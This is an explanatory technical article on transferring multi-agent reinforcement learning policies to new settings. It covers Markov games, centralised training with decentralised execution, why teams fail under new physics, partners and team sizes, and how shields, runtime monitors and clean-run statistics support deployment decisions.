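# Verification and safeguards for deploying transferred multi-agent reinforcement learning policies in new settings

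## What does it mean to deploy a team of learned policies in a new setting?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a family of methods for training several controllers, called agents, at once by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may be cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse or electronic signs along a road. Learning takes many trials, and the early ones tend to go badly, so developers usually run them in a simulator. They then deploy the trained agents elsewhere. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes how agents trained in a traffic simulator took over 67 speed-limit signs on a highway near Nashville, Tennessee, in March 2024.

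Somebody has to decide whether deploying the team in a new setting is safe. A good record in the simulator helps, but the target setting, where the team will work, may differ from the source setting, where it learned. The agents may receive different sensor readings, their actions may have different effects, or they may have to work with partners they didn't train with.

### From one learner to a Markov game

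Reinforcement learning with a single agent is a loop, which Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) break into a few parts in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*. The environment is in some state, a full description of the situation at one moment. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out much of the state, and takes an action. The state then changes according to a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to favour actions that bring more reward over time.

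In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a policy of this kind for model cars. Every tenth of a second, the policy takes in 32 numbers, including the distances to the road boundaries and the lane centreline, and outputs a speed and a steering angle. The car gains reward for following its path and keeping up its speed, and loses reward for collisions and for coming too close to another car or the edge of the road.

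Once a second learning car joins the first, where either of them ends up depends on what both do. The usual model for this is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game, which Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, trace to work by Shapley in 1953 and Littman in 1994. At each step the environment is in one state. Every agent receives its own observation of that state and chooses its own action. The state and all the actions together fix the probabilities of the next state, and each agent then collects its own reward. In symbols, a Markov game with $n$ agents is a tuple

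$$\langle n, S, \{O^i\}, \{A^i\}, P, \{R^i\}, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $O^i$ and $A^i$ are the observations and actions open to agent $i$, and $R^i$ is its reward function. The transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^n)$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents take the actions $a^1$ to $a^n$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Agent $i$ looks for a policy $\pi_i$ that makes its expected total reward as large as possible:

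$$J^i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r^i_t\right]$$

The left-hand side lists every agent's policy because a car's score depends on how the other cars drive. A claim about one policy's performance or safety is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the other agents' policies. The set of all the policies, $(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$, is called the joint policy.

If all agents receive the same reward, the game is cooperative. If one agent's gain is another's loss, it is competitive, and many games mix the two. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) models the cooperative case as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a close relative of the Markov game with one team reward. It also lets a policy depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, since a single observation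 may reveal little of the state. For example, a car can work out how fast a neighbouring car is approaching by comparing that car's positions over the last few seconds.

### Learning together, acting apart

A developer can read everything in a simulator, including the exact state and every agent's observation and policy, but an agent in the field has only its own sensors and perhaps a message from a neighbour. Most cooperative methods use the simulator's extra information during training but not afterwards, an arrangement known as centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE).

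A common version trains actor networks, which are the agents' policies, and critic networks, which estimate the team's future reward. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an actor draws its action from the local observation alone, $a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$, while a critic may compute $V(s)$ from the full state, or $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ from the state and everyone's actions. The training algorithm compares the rewards received with the critic's estimate and adjusts the actor accordingly. The critic is needed only during training, so only the actors are deployed.

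The alternative is a central controller that reads all the sensors and chooses every agent's action. As Amato explains, this assumes fast and free communication at every step, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five possible actions, eight agents have 390,625 joint actions, and sixty-seven agents have about $7 \times 10^{46}$. Under decentralised execution, each agent chooses only among its own five actions.

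Developers often give all agents the same parameters, a technique called parameter sharing. The shared network learns from every agent's experience, and after training each agent runs its own copy locally, as *Scalable Reinforcement Learning Policies for Multi-Agent Control* (2020) describes. The copies can still act differently at any given moment because their observations differ. Sharing shortens training and suits agents with similar observations and rewards. Christianos and colleagues give the example of a team of robots running a restaurant, where the cooks need not each learn separately how to chop, but cooks and waiters have almost nothing in common. In such a team, a developer can train one network per role or add each agent's index number to the input.

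Sharing one network also lets a team grow after training. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) describes the project that produced the Nashville policy, which was trained with eight signs. All signs had the same kind of observation, the same actions and the same objective, so one network could serve them all. That network takes in five numbers: the traffic speed and the occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) near its own sign and near the next sign upstream, plus the speed limit that the next sign downstream has just set. The number of inputs stays at five however many signs there are, so an engineer can equip a ninth sign, or a sixty-seventh, by copying the network. A network that took in the readings of all eight sensors would have no input for a ninth. The critic may well have needed a fixed team size, but it is not used after training.

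### What can change between source and target

Zero-shot deployment means using a policy in the target setting with no further training there. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady et al., 2025) orders approaches by how much adaptation they require, starting with zero-shot deployment. Next is conditioning on context, where the policy receives extra information about the task or its partners but its parameters stay fixed, so this too involves no further training. Fine-tuning adds some training in the target setting, and full retraining starts over there. A policy with memory can change its behaviour during a run, for instance by braking earlier after a few sluggish responses, and the deployment is still zero-shot as long as the parameters don't change.

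For a single agent, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the idea a formal shape. A variable called the context stands for whatever is fixed within one run but may vary from run to run, such as the weather, the road surface or the destination. The context can alter the transition rule, the observations, the starting state and the reward. The policy learns on a set of contexts $C_{train}$ and then has to work on another set, $C_{test}$. Writing $R(\pi, C)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over the contexts in $C$, the generalisation gap is

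$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{train}) - R(\pi, C_{test})$$

A team can face changes that this single-agent picture leaves out. Hu and colleagues sort deployment changes into three groups: task and dynamics, population and role, and partner and convention. Task and dynamics are worth separating, because moving from simulator to reality normally changes the dynamics but not the goal. This gives four kinds of change, each affecting a different part of the Markov game.

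A change in physics or sensing alters the transition rule $P$, or the way observations arise from states. In the simulator that Beerwerth and colleagues use, a command to a model car takes effect instantly and without error. The physical 1:18-scale cars have noisy sensors and motors that respond late, and a ceiling camera reports their positions after a delay. The researchers moved the trained actor onto these cars without fine-tuning. Its goal was unchanged, but the same steering command now had a slightly different effect.

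Team size is the number of agents, $n$. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) selected one policy from a team of four that had learned to collect objects, and copied it into teams of three, four and five. The new team of four served as a reference because only the copying was new. Density is related to team size but can change separately. The Nashville team grew from eight signs to sixty-seven while the average spacing stayed at about half a mile, so each sign still had neighbours at a familiar distance. Putting sixty-seven signs on the seven-mile training road would have changed the density as well.

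New partners leave the game as it was: the states, actions, rewards and physics are all the same, and only the other agents' policies differ. For any one agent, though, its partners are part of the environment, because their choices feed into the next state. If $a^{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and if for simplicity the others act on the full state, then agent $i$ in effect faces the transition rule

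$$P_i(s' \mid s, a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a^{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^i, a^{-i})$$

This rule changes with a new $\pi_{-i}$, even on the same road in the same weather. *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that loses contact with its squad and must immediately work with an unfamiliar ground unit. Research on ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination deals with such cases. In ad hoc teamwork, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) defines it, the designer controls a single agent, and its teammates follow simple heuristics or frozen policies. In zero-shot coordination, the agent must succeed with new partners at first contact. In the version that *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) studies, the partners may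 have a network design or training history that the agent has never encountered, and there is no fine-tuning.

The fourth kind of change is in the task, and so in the reward $R$. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) presents a method for giving a trained team new instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. An instruction might be to visit the loading bay and then the charging point without entering a certain corridor. A central planner breaks the instruction into subtasks, each with a place to reach and places to avoid, and the agents' existing policies carry these out. The method requires policies that take the current subtask as an input, because a policy without that input would continue with its old task.

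In practice, moving a team to a new setting often involves several changes at once. The model cars trained in groups of four at one intersection, then drove the whole map in groups of three. Li and colleagues consider teams whose members join and leave during a task, in new places and with new partners.

### Protection before, during and over time

An operator also needs to define what safe means. The reward function is a poor definition because it trades safety against other goals. The model cars, for instance, lose reward for a collision but gain it for speed. A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen, or of how rare it must be, such as that no two cars ever touch, or that the chance of a collision in an hour's driving stays below one in ten thousand. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*,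 combine several methods of protecting such properties in one scheme. The methods are easiest to tell apart by when they act.

Testing and formal verification come before deployment. Testing, or empirical verification, means running trials in simulation or in the world and drawing a conclusion with a stated statistical confidence. A useful form is the shadow test, in which the policy runs on live data but its decisions have no effect. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system has a given property. The proof covers every case the model allows, including those no tester thought of, but it applies only to the model.

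A shield acts at every single step. It stands between the policy and the controls and checks each proposed action before anything moves. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe a gate that admits, modifies or rejects what a learned policy proposes. In a version without modification, if $g_t$ is the proposal at time $t$ and $\hat{A}_t$ is the set of actions that the gate permits, the action that takes place is

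$$a_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{if } g_t \in \hat{A}_t \\ \text{fallback} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the policy has no other route to the controls. The fallback is a simpler behaviour that engineers have certified separately. On the model cars, a shield might refuse any command that would bring two cars into the same spot within the next second.

A runtime monitor tracks the system over a longer period than a shield does. Each command may pass the shield even as the camera delay gradually rises or the number of cars on the road exceeds that in any training run. The monitor compares such quantities with set limits and raises an alarm when one leaves its range, and a fallback then takes control. Zheng and colleagues base this layer on the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs under a monitor, with a verified safe controller as backup. A shield and a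 monitor can use the same fallback, but the shield needs only one proposed action to trigger it, whereas the monitor may need minutes or days of readings.

### The operator's options

The operator is the organisation that deploys the joint policy and is responsible for what it does. A different organisation may have trained the policy. In Nashville, university researchers developed the policy, while the traffic management centre and the Tennessee Department of Transportation set constraints that the posted speed limits had to satisfy.

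An operator with a trained team and a new setting has four options. It can deploy the team unchanged. It can deploy with limits, by writing down the operating conditions (the range of places, traffic, weather, team sizes and partners for which the approval holds) and perhaps requiring a shield or a monitor. It can have the policies retrained on something closer to the new setting and then judge the new ones. Or it can decline to deploy the team and keep its current controller. It can justify any form of deployment with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the model cars, a limited approval might allow three cars, on this map only, with the camera delay under a fixed number of milliseconds, and require every car to stop as soon as one of those conditions fails.

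## Why does a team that worked in training fail elsewhere?

A team learns to handle the situations that come up in training, and a new setting brings others. This is also true of a single robot, but in a team, any one agent can push all the others into unfamiliar situations. Two agents can also collide while each does exactly what it learned to do.

### Small errors accumulate

Suppose a policy picks a bad action once in every thousand steps. For the model cars, which decide ten times a second, 200 steps is twenty seconds of driving. If errors are independent of one another, the chance that one car makes at least one error in that time is

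$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Five cars make 1,000 decisions in the same twenty seconds, and the chance of at least one error among them is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Most of these errors would be harmless on their own, since a car that steers a little wide can steer back. But errors are not independent, because one agent's bad action changes the state for every agent. The others then have to act in a situation they may never have encountered, and their own error rates rise. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first error raises every agent's error rate from 0.1% to 5% per step. The chance that the five cars make another error within the next ten steps then rises from 5% to 92%.

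The assumption that errors are independent also fails when the agents share one network, because copies that receive similar observations tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In the extreme case, where all five cars always err together, the chance of any error in twenty seconds drops back to 18%, but when an error happens, no car can compensate for the others.

Much of the evidence on unfamiliar situations comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering onion soup. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research and put their trained agents online. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report in *OvercookedV2* that these agents stop making progress when a human partner leaves plates on several counters, which is odd but harmless.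 The agents can still perform every step of the recipe, but they stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down.

Differences between simulated and real physics also cause errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, measured these errors on two small ground vehicles. In their simulator, the command for a full step ahead moves a vehicle 0.20 m. With a policy trained by domain randomisation, a common technique that varies the simulator's physics from run to run, the real vehicle moved 0.134 m on average. At that rate, it is 0.66 m short of its simulated position after ten commands. The policy can detect the shortfall and issue more commands, but by then the vehicle is late for whatever the other vehicle is doing.

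Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much such a mismatch can cost:

$$|V_{real} - V_{sim}| \le \frac{\gamma L_V}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

$V$ is the expected total reward in each world, and $\epsilon$ is the most that the real and simulated states can differ, on average, after one identical action. $L_V$ is the most that the expected reward can change per unit of distance between two states. One step of mismatch therefore lowers the expected reward by at most $\gamma L_V \epsilon$. Each later step adds the same amount, discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$, and the sum is the right-hand side. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 99 times $L_V\epsilon$. The formula is more useful for performance than for safety, because close to an obstacle a few centimetres separate a good run from a crash, so $L_V$ is very large there and the bound rules out very little.

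Some errors occur only in teams, such as when robots finish their actions at different times. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, trained wheeled robots to carry blocks and ramps and build with them. In the training simulator, all robots finish their actions at the same time. On a real floor, moving forward by one block takes about a second from a standstill and less if the robot is already rolling, while turning takes longer. After one "step", some robots have finished and others haven't, so the team is in a state that the simulator never produces. Liu and colleagues found that, under the three existing methods they tested, the number of steps their two vehicles needed to finish the same task differed by 5.6 to 11.5 on average, or roughly one to two seconds. The model cars described in the previous section also had more collisions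 in the laboratory than in simulation.

### Conflicts grow faster than the team

A team of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that can get in each other's way. Five agents make 10 pairs and ten make 45, so doubling the team more than quadruples the possible conflicts. If each pair had a 1% chance of a conflict in an hour, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 10% for five agents and 36% for ten. If the floor stayed the same size, the 1% would also rise, because the agents would meet more often.

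The number of pairs that matter depends on which agents can affect each other. Nashville's 67 speed-limit signs form 2,211 possible pairs, but each sign responds mainly to its neighbours, and a line of 67 signs has only 66 neighbouring pairs. In an open warehouse, all the robots can end up at the same crossing, so any two of them may interact.

Counting pairs probably understates the problem, because some conflicts arise only when three agents interact. Two robots that correctly give way to a third may back into each other. A team of five contains 10 possible groups of three, and a team of ten contains 120. A policy that trained in a team of four may have learned to handle three others at a crossing, but it has had no practice with six others.

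### Private conventions

Two robots approach each other in a corridor just wide enough for both. Each can keep to its own left or right. They pass if both keep left or both keep right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they are on the same side and collide.

Now a developer trains team A. Early on, by chance, its robots keep right slightly more often than left. That earns reward, training strengthens the habit, and in the end they always keep right. Team B starts from different random numbers and ends up always keeping left. In tests, each team passes safely every time. Put one robot from each team in the corridor, and they collide every time. Neither policy has a fault that a test of its own team could reveal. (The critics would be no help either, since each learned its value estimates with the old partner.)

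Coordination Ring, one of the five Overcooked kitchens that Carroll and colleagues designed, is a loop around a central counter. Agents that had trained only with each other usually expected traffic to move in a particular direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, during a given part of the job. People have no such preference, so the agents often ran into them and kept doing so until the person gave way. In a study with 60 people, agents that had trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher than these agents.

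Training a team only with itself is called self-play. To measure how much a team depends on private conventions, researchers compare its self-play score with the score when agents from separate training runs are paired, which is called cross-play. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited supply of hints. Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

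The remedy they propose, other-play, is easiest to see in a smaller game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they score 1 point, except that one lever pays only 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, but a stranger has no way of knowing which, and matches it about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can identify from the rules alone. Other-play finds it by relabelling the partner's world at random during training. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, the method looks for

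$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

In the corridor, the relabelling swaps left and right, so a robot that always keeps right collides in half of its training runs. It does better with a rule that doesn't mention sides, such as having the robot nearer to its end of the corridor back out and wait. This takes some extra time, much as choosing the 0.9 lever earns a tenth of a point less.

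Other-play needs a list of the symmetries in advance, which is easy to write for Hanabi's colours but much harder for a road junction. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) presents a way to avoid conventions without such a list. The table gives average scores from these studies and from Gessler and colleagues, who reused the 2019 kitchens with ten agents per method.

| Game | Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
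|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, two players | Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Hanabi, two players | Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Hanabi, two players | Other-play with an extra prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Hanabi, three players | Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| Hanabi, three players | Off-belief learning | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | Self-play | 214 | 96 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | Self-play from unusual states | 269 | 198 |
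| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | Self-play | 163 | 59 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | Self-play from unusual states | 184 | 140 |
| OvercookedV2, hidden recipe | Self-play | 154 | −55 |
| OvercookedV2, hidden recipe | Self-play from unusual states | 156 | −17 |

An agent may fail with a new partner because their conventions clash or because the partner leads it into states it has never seen. These failures look the same from outside, but the Overcooked rows separate them. Gessler and colleagues collected states from games between mismatched agents and started training episodes from them, while still training each agent only with itself. In the original kitchens, this closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play, so a good part of the failure came from unfamiliar states. However, the mismatched agents were the same ones that later met in the test, which an operator with unknown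 partners can't arrange. The researchers then built kitchens where only one cook can see which recipe is due. Agents in these kitchens invent signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, and training from unfamiliar states does little to help when a partner reads the signal differently.

Good cross-play doesn't guarantee success with people, either. Hu, Lerer and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two agents. The self-play agent averaged 9.15 with people, although it had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds. The other-play agent did better, averaging 15.75 with people, but 45% of its games still ended early because the players had used up their allowance of mistakes.

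### Unseen partners in unseen places

Cross-play between runs of the same program could also be too easy a test, because two suppliers would write their own code even if they had agreed on a training method. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated this by making 22 versions of an other-play program, with different network types, learning-rate schedules and similar details. They kept the 11 versions whose teams played competently. In a cooperative card game called Yokai, partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average and partners from different versions scored 4.85, no real difference. This is reassuring for one method in one game, but the test did not cover suppliers who use different methods altogether.

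Training can also be set up so that separate runs arrive at the same behaviour. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves, for policies simple enough to write out as a table, that a large enough reward for acting randomly leads every run to the same joint policy. Cross-play scores then equal self-play scores. In Hanabi, with neural networks, the approach gave the best cross-play between runs up to that time. However, compatible policies can still be unsafe. If the corridor robots could only choose a side, and had nothing to tell the sides apart, every run would learn to choose at random. Two robots would then collide half the time, whether or not they had trained together.

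Most of this research varies the partner and keeps the environment fixed. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reverses this, with a single self-play policy trained on kitchens from a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. The policy did better in cross-play than agents trained with many partners in one kitchen. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that varied partners are often not enough, and they create virtual variants of an environment by blocking some of its states.

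The most recent work suggests that a team needs variety in both partners and environments. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, first trained a set of self-play agents on many generated layouts and kept early, middle and late versions of each as partners of different skill. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again on many layouts, and had it predict the next state as it played, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

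Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested their new agent in a simple task where two players must meet at the same one of two goals. Agents trained on fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved. The policy trained only on varied positions coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both changed it scored about half as much as the new agent. In this task, at least, varying the positions did not by itself prevent agents from learning conventions that new partners don't share. In Overcooked, methods trained on a single kitchen failed on 100 new ones. The new agent also scored highest with 73 human players in two of the original kitchens, although it had never seen those kitchens and several of its rivals had trained in them. However, every new kitchen came from the same generator, with the same ingredients and rules, and the researchers say that the agent's performance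 is limited by how varied its training partners and layouts are.

All these agents already have a way of coordinating before they meet. An alternative is to let partners work one out when they meet, as people do when they catch each other's eye in a doorway. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) takes a step in this direction by using a shared focus of attention as the signal between agents that trained separately.

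### What training can do in advance

Domain randomisation is the standard precaution against differences in physics. In each training run, the developer draws values for properties such as friction, delay and sensor noise from a range, hoping that the real values fall within it. This requires no data from the target setting. But it can only vary what the simulator represents, and Zhao and colleagues point out that it scales badly with team size. With several robots, a developer also has to vary how they differ from one another, for example in how late each one responds. Too much variation can produce a policy that is too cautious to do its task.

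Choosing what to vary in a simulator takes judgement, because some variations help transfer and others hurt it. Labiosa and Hanna (2025), in *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation*, trained pairs of humanoid robots to play football in a crude simulator, where robots are rectangles and the ball slows at a fixed rate. They added random noise to the ball's movement whenever a robot pushed it. The resulting policy scored in 50 of 60 trials on real robots, while a version trained without that noise scored in 17. Without the noise, the agents learned to push the ball along instead of kicking it, which works only if the ball rolls perfectly. Training with noise in the robots' observations, however, made results worse when they tested the policies in a more realistic simulator. Some deliberate errors in the simulator also helped. Training with robots about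 four times their real size raised the score on real robots from 31 of 60 to 50. Labiosa and Hanna think the oversized robots learned to keep their distance from others. That can't fully explain the gain on real robots, since most of it came in the task with no opponent on the field.

Zhao and colleagues trained a policy for their building robots in a fast, simple simulator, then ran it in Gazebo, a slower and more realistic simulator where the robots' actions drift out of step as they do in reality. They took a handful of unusual states from three of the Gazebo runs and retrained the policy in the simple simulator with those states as starting points. In the cooperative task, the original policy succeeded in 96.9% of runs in the simple simulator and 46.7% in Gazebo. Domain randomisation alone raised the Gazebo figure to 50%, unusual starting states alone raised it to 66.7%, and the two together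 raised it to 76.7%.

The paper reports the rise from 46.7% to 66.7% as a 20% improvement in transfer from simulation to reality, but the rise is 20 percentage points and was measured in Gazebo, not on the physical robots. With 30 runs per method, the difference is 20 successes against 14, which could be luck, although a second, competitive task showed the same ordering. The poor result for domain randomisation is also weak evidence about the technique in general, because Zhao and colleagues randomised only whether a robot carried out its action or stood still. The method also needs a first run in the target setting, or in a good copy of it, to find the unusual states, and it covers only the states that this run happened to reach.

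In Liu and colleagues' IDEA, the policy chooses from a short list of effects, such as "ahead by 0.20 m" or "turn left by 0.15 radians", instead of setting motor commands. A conventional feedback controller on each vehicle measures the movement and corrects it to match the chosen effect. The real vehicles moved 0.194 m for a commanded 0.20 m. This makes $\epsilon$ in the formula above smaller without the need to model friction. To keep the vehicles in step, each one signals when it is ready, and a coordinating vehicle signals both to start the next action. The policy also trains on many different arrangements of obstacles.

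The experiment covered four navigation tasks, including a maze and a gate that only one vehicle can pass at a time, with ten real runs per task for each method. In 40 runs, IDEA had no collisions and ran out of time 4 times, while domain randomisation had 9 collisions and ran out of time 17 times. Two methods that adapt to the physics while running had 6 and 7 collisions. The differences are large for such a small experiment, but IDEA had good conditions. A motion-capture system gave the vehicles their positions, the obstacles stood still, and a local wireless network carried the start signals. Waiting for those signals also made the runs longer.

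Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues paired robots from separate training runs or added robots after training. More precise movement would not have prevented the collision in the corridor, because both robots moved exactly as their policies directed. Adding a third vehicle at the narrow gate would increase the number of pairs that could conflict from one to three, and the policies had only learned to give way to one other vehicle.

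## What can tests before deployment show?

The IDEA vehicles in the previous section completed 40 real runs without a collision. How much an operator can rely on that record depends on how closely the trials resembled the target setting and on how the tester chose and counted them.

### From simulator to road

Testers usually begin in the simulator where the team learned, then move towards more realistic and expensive trials. Simulated trials cost so little that a tester can run hundreds of thousands of them, including ones that would wreck real vehicles. But the policies have already adapted to this simulator, including its inaccuracies, so tests there can't expose those inaccuracies.

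A more detailed simulator removes some of the differences between simulation and the real system by including the delays, noise and slow responses that engineers have measured. They call it a digital twin if they have fitted it to measurements from the particular system it imitates. Physical trials, in a laboratory or on a closed track, also include effects that nobody has measured or thought of. These trials run in real time, equipment can break, and people have to reposition the cars between runs.

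Trials in the target setting come last. A shadow test runs the policy on real sensor readings without carrying out its decisions, so it can't show how other road users would react to them. Only a live trial, on a small scale at first, can show that.

Ideally, each stage changes one thing, so that a tester who gets a worse result knows where to look. This is hard to arrange.

### The model-car benchmark

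Beerwerth and colleagues trained three policies from different random seeds, all on a single intersection. They then tested each policy in the training simulator, in a digital twin and on the real model cars, using the whole map, which adds a highway loop and ramps. In each environment, they ran each policy three times from each of three starting arrangements, for a total of 27 runs. Each run had three cars and lasted 18 seconds. The simulator and twin runs started from the positions measured in the corresponding laboratory runs.

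Two cars counted as colliding only if they overlapped for at least three consecutive steps (0.3 seconds), because errors in the camera's position estimates can make cars appear to touch. After a collision in the laboratory, somebody put the cars back on the road near the same spot. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the 27 runs.

| Measure | Simulator | Digital twin | Real model cars |
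|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 m | 0.37 ± 1.33 | 2.10 ± 2.80 | 4.49 ± 6.26 |
| Metres driven outside the lane per 100 m | 45.99 ± 6.69 | 38.80 ± 9.57 | 41.09 ± 7.21 |
| Distance from the centreline (m) | 0.050 ± 0.009 | 0.041 ± 0.010 | 0.044 ± 0.010 |
| Speed (m/s) | 0.759 ± 0.024 | 0.771 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.035 |

The real cars collided about twelve times as often as the simulated ones, but they kept to their lanes slightly better because a separate trajectory controller smoothed out jerky steering. In the training simulator, the policy's speed and steering commands act directly on the car. In the twin and the laboratory, the commands first become a short planned path, and the controller steers the car along it. An operator who had looked only at lane keeping would have concluded that the policies drove better in reality.

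The step from simulator to twin introduced both more realistic physics and a new controller, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the extra collisions. The step from twin to laboratory is easier to interpret because the controller stayed the same. The collision rate roughly doubled in that step.

Even that doubling is uncertain. In an 18-second run, the three cars together cover about 40 m, so a single collision counts as about 2.5 per 100 m. The simulator's rate of 0.37 comes from only about four collisions in all 27 runs, the twin's 2.10 from about 24, and the laboratory's 4.49 from roughly fifty. A simple calculation that treats the runs as independent gives a difference between twin and laboratory of 2.4 collisions per 100 m, with a margin of error of about 2.6, so chance could just about explain it. The laboratory test totals eight minutes of driving, whereas each policy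 had trained on about four million samples, or more than 110 hours at a tenth of a second per sample.

Collisions in the laboratory were concentrated in some of the runs. The standard deviation across runs was 6.26, but it would have been about 3.4 if collisions had happened at random and at the same rate in every run. Some policies or starting positions may have been much worse than others, or one collision may have made the next more likely. In either case, the average is a poor guide to how many collisions a bad run can have.

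The laboratory has 20 cars, but the researchers used three because preliminary trials with larger teams, such as five cars, led to frequent collisions and repeated manual interventions. The published rates therefore come from a team size at which the test ran smoothly enough to finish. Beerwerth and colleagues argue that going from four cars in training to three in the test makes little difference, since each car observes a fixed number of nearby cars. Fixing that number keeps the format of the observations the same, but the number of possible conflicts still changes with team size.

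The benchmark also combines new roads with new hardware. Every test used the full map, so even the simulator's 0.37 includes any trouble caused by the unfamiliar roads. The researchers state that they did not separate the two changes. Citing earlier work in which their policies coped well with new parts of the map, they attribute the differences in results between environments to the environments themselves. But the two changes may interact. For example, a ramp could be harmless when steering takes effect instantly but dangerous when it lags. A tester would also need runs on the original intersection in all three environments to find out.

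### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an operator can accept a failure in fewer than 1% of runs, and a team completes $n$ runs without one. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The tester rules out every $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value that remains is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

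The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A limit of 1% takes 299 clean runs, because $0.99^{298}$ is still slightly above 0.05. A limit of 10% takes 29, and 0.1% takes 2,995. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the tester needs about 470 runs in all to get below 1%. IDEA's 40 runs without a collision put its collision rate below about 7%, if the runs count as independent draws from one set of conditions.

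The amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical for rare and serious events. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) write in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* that automated cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

The 95% is how often the procedure avoids a mistake. A team that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If a developer submits twenty such teams, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A developer who retrains after every failure and restarts the count is doing much the same thing. The tester therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

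### What counts as one trial?

A run with five cars should count as one trial, because the cars share a floor, a camera and a starting arrangement, and they react to one another. If the camera lags, all five steer by old positions. A collision between two cars is one event, but counting each car separately would record two failures. Counting 100 clean runs as 500 clean trials would therefore lower the bound from 3% to 0.6% without justification.

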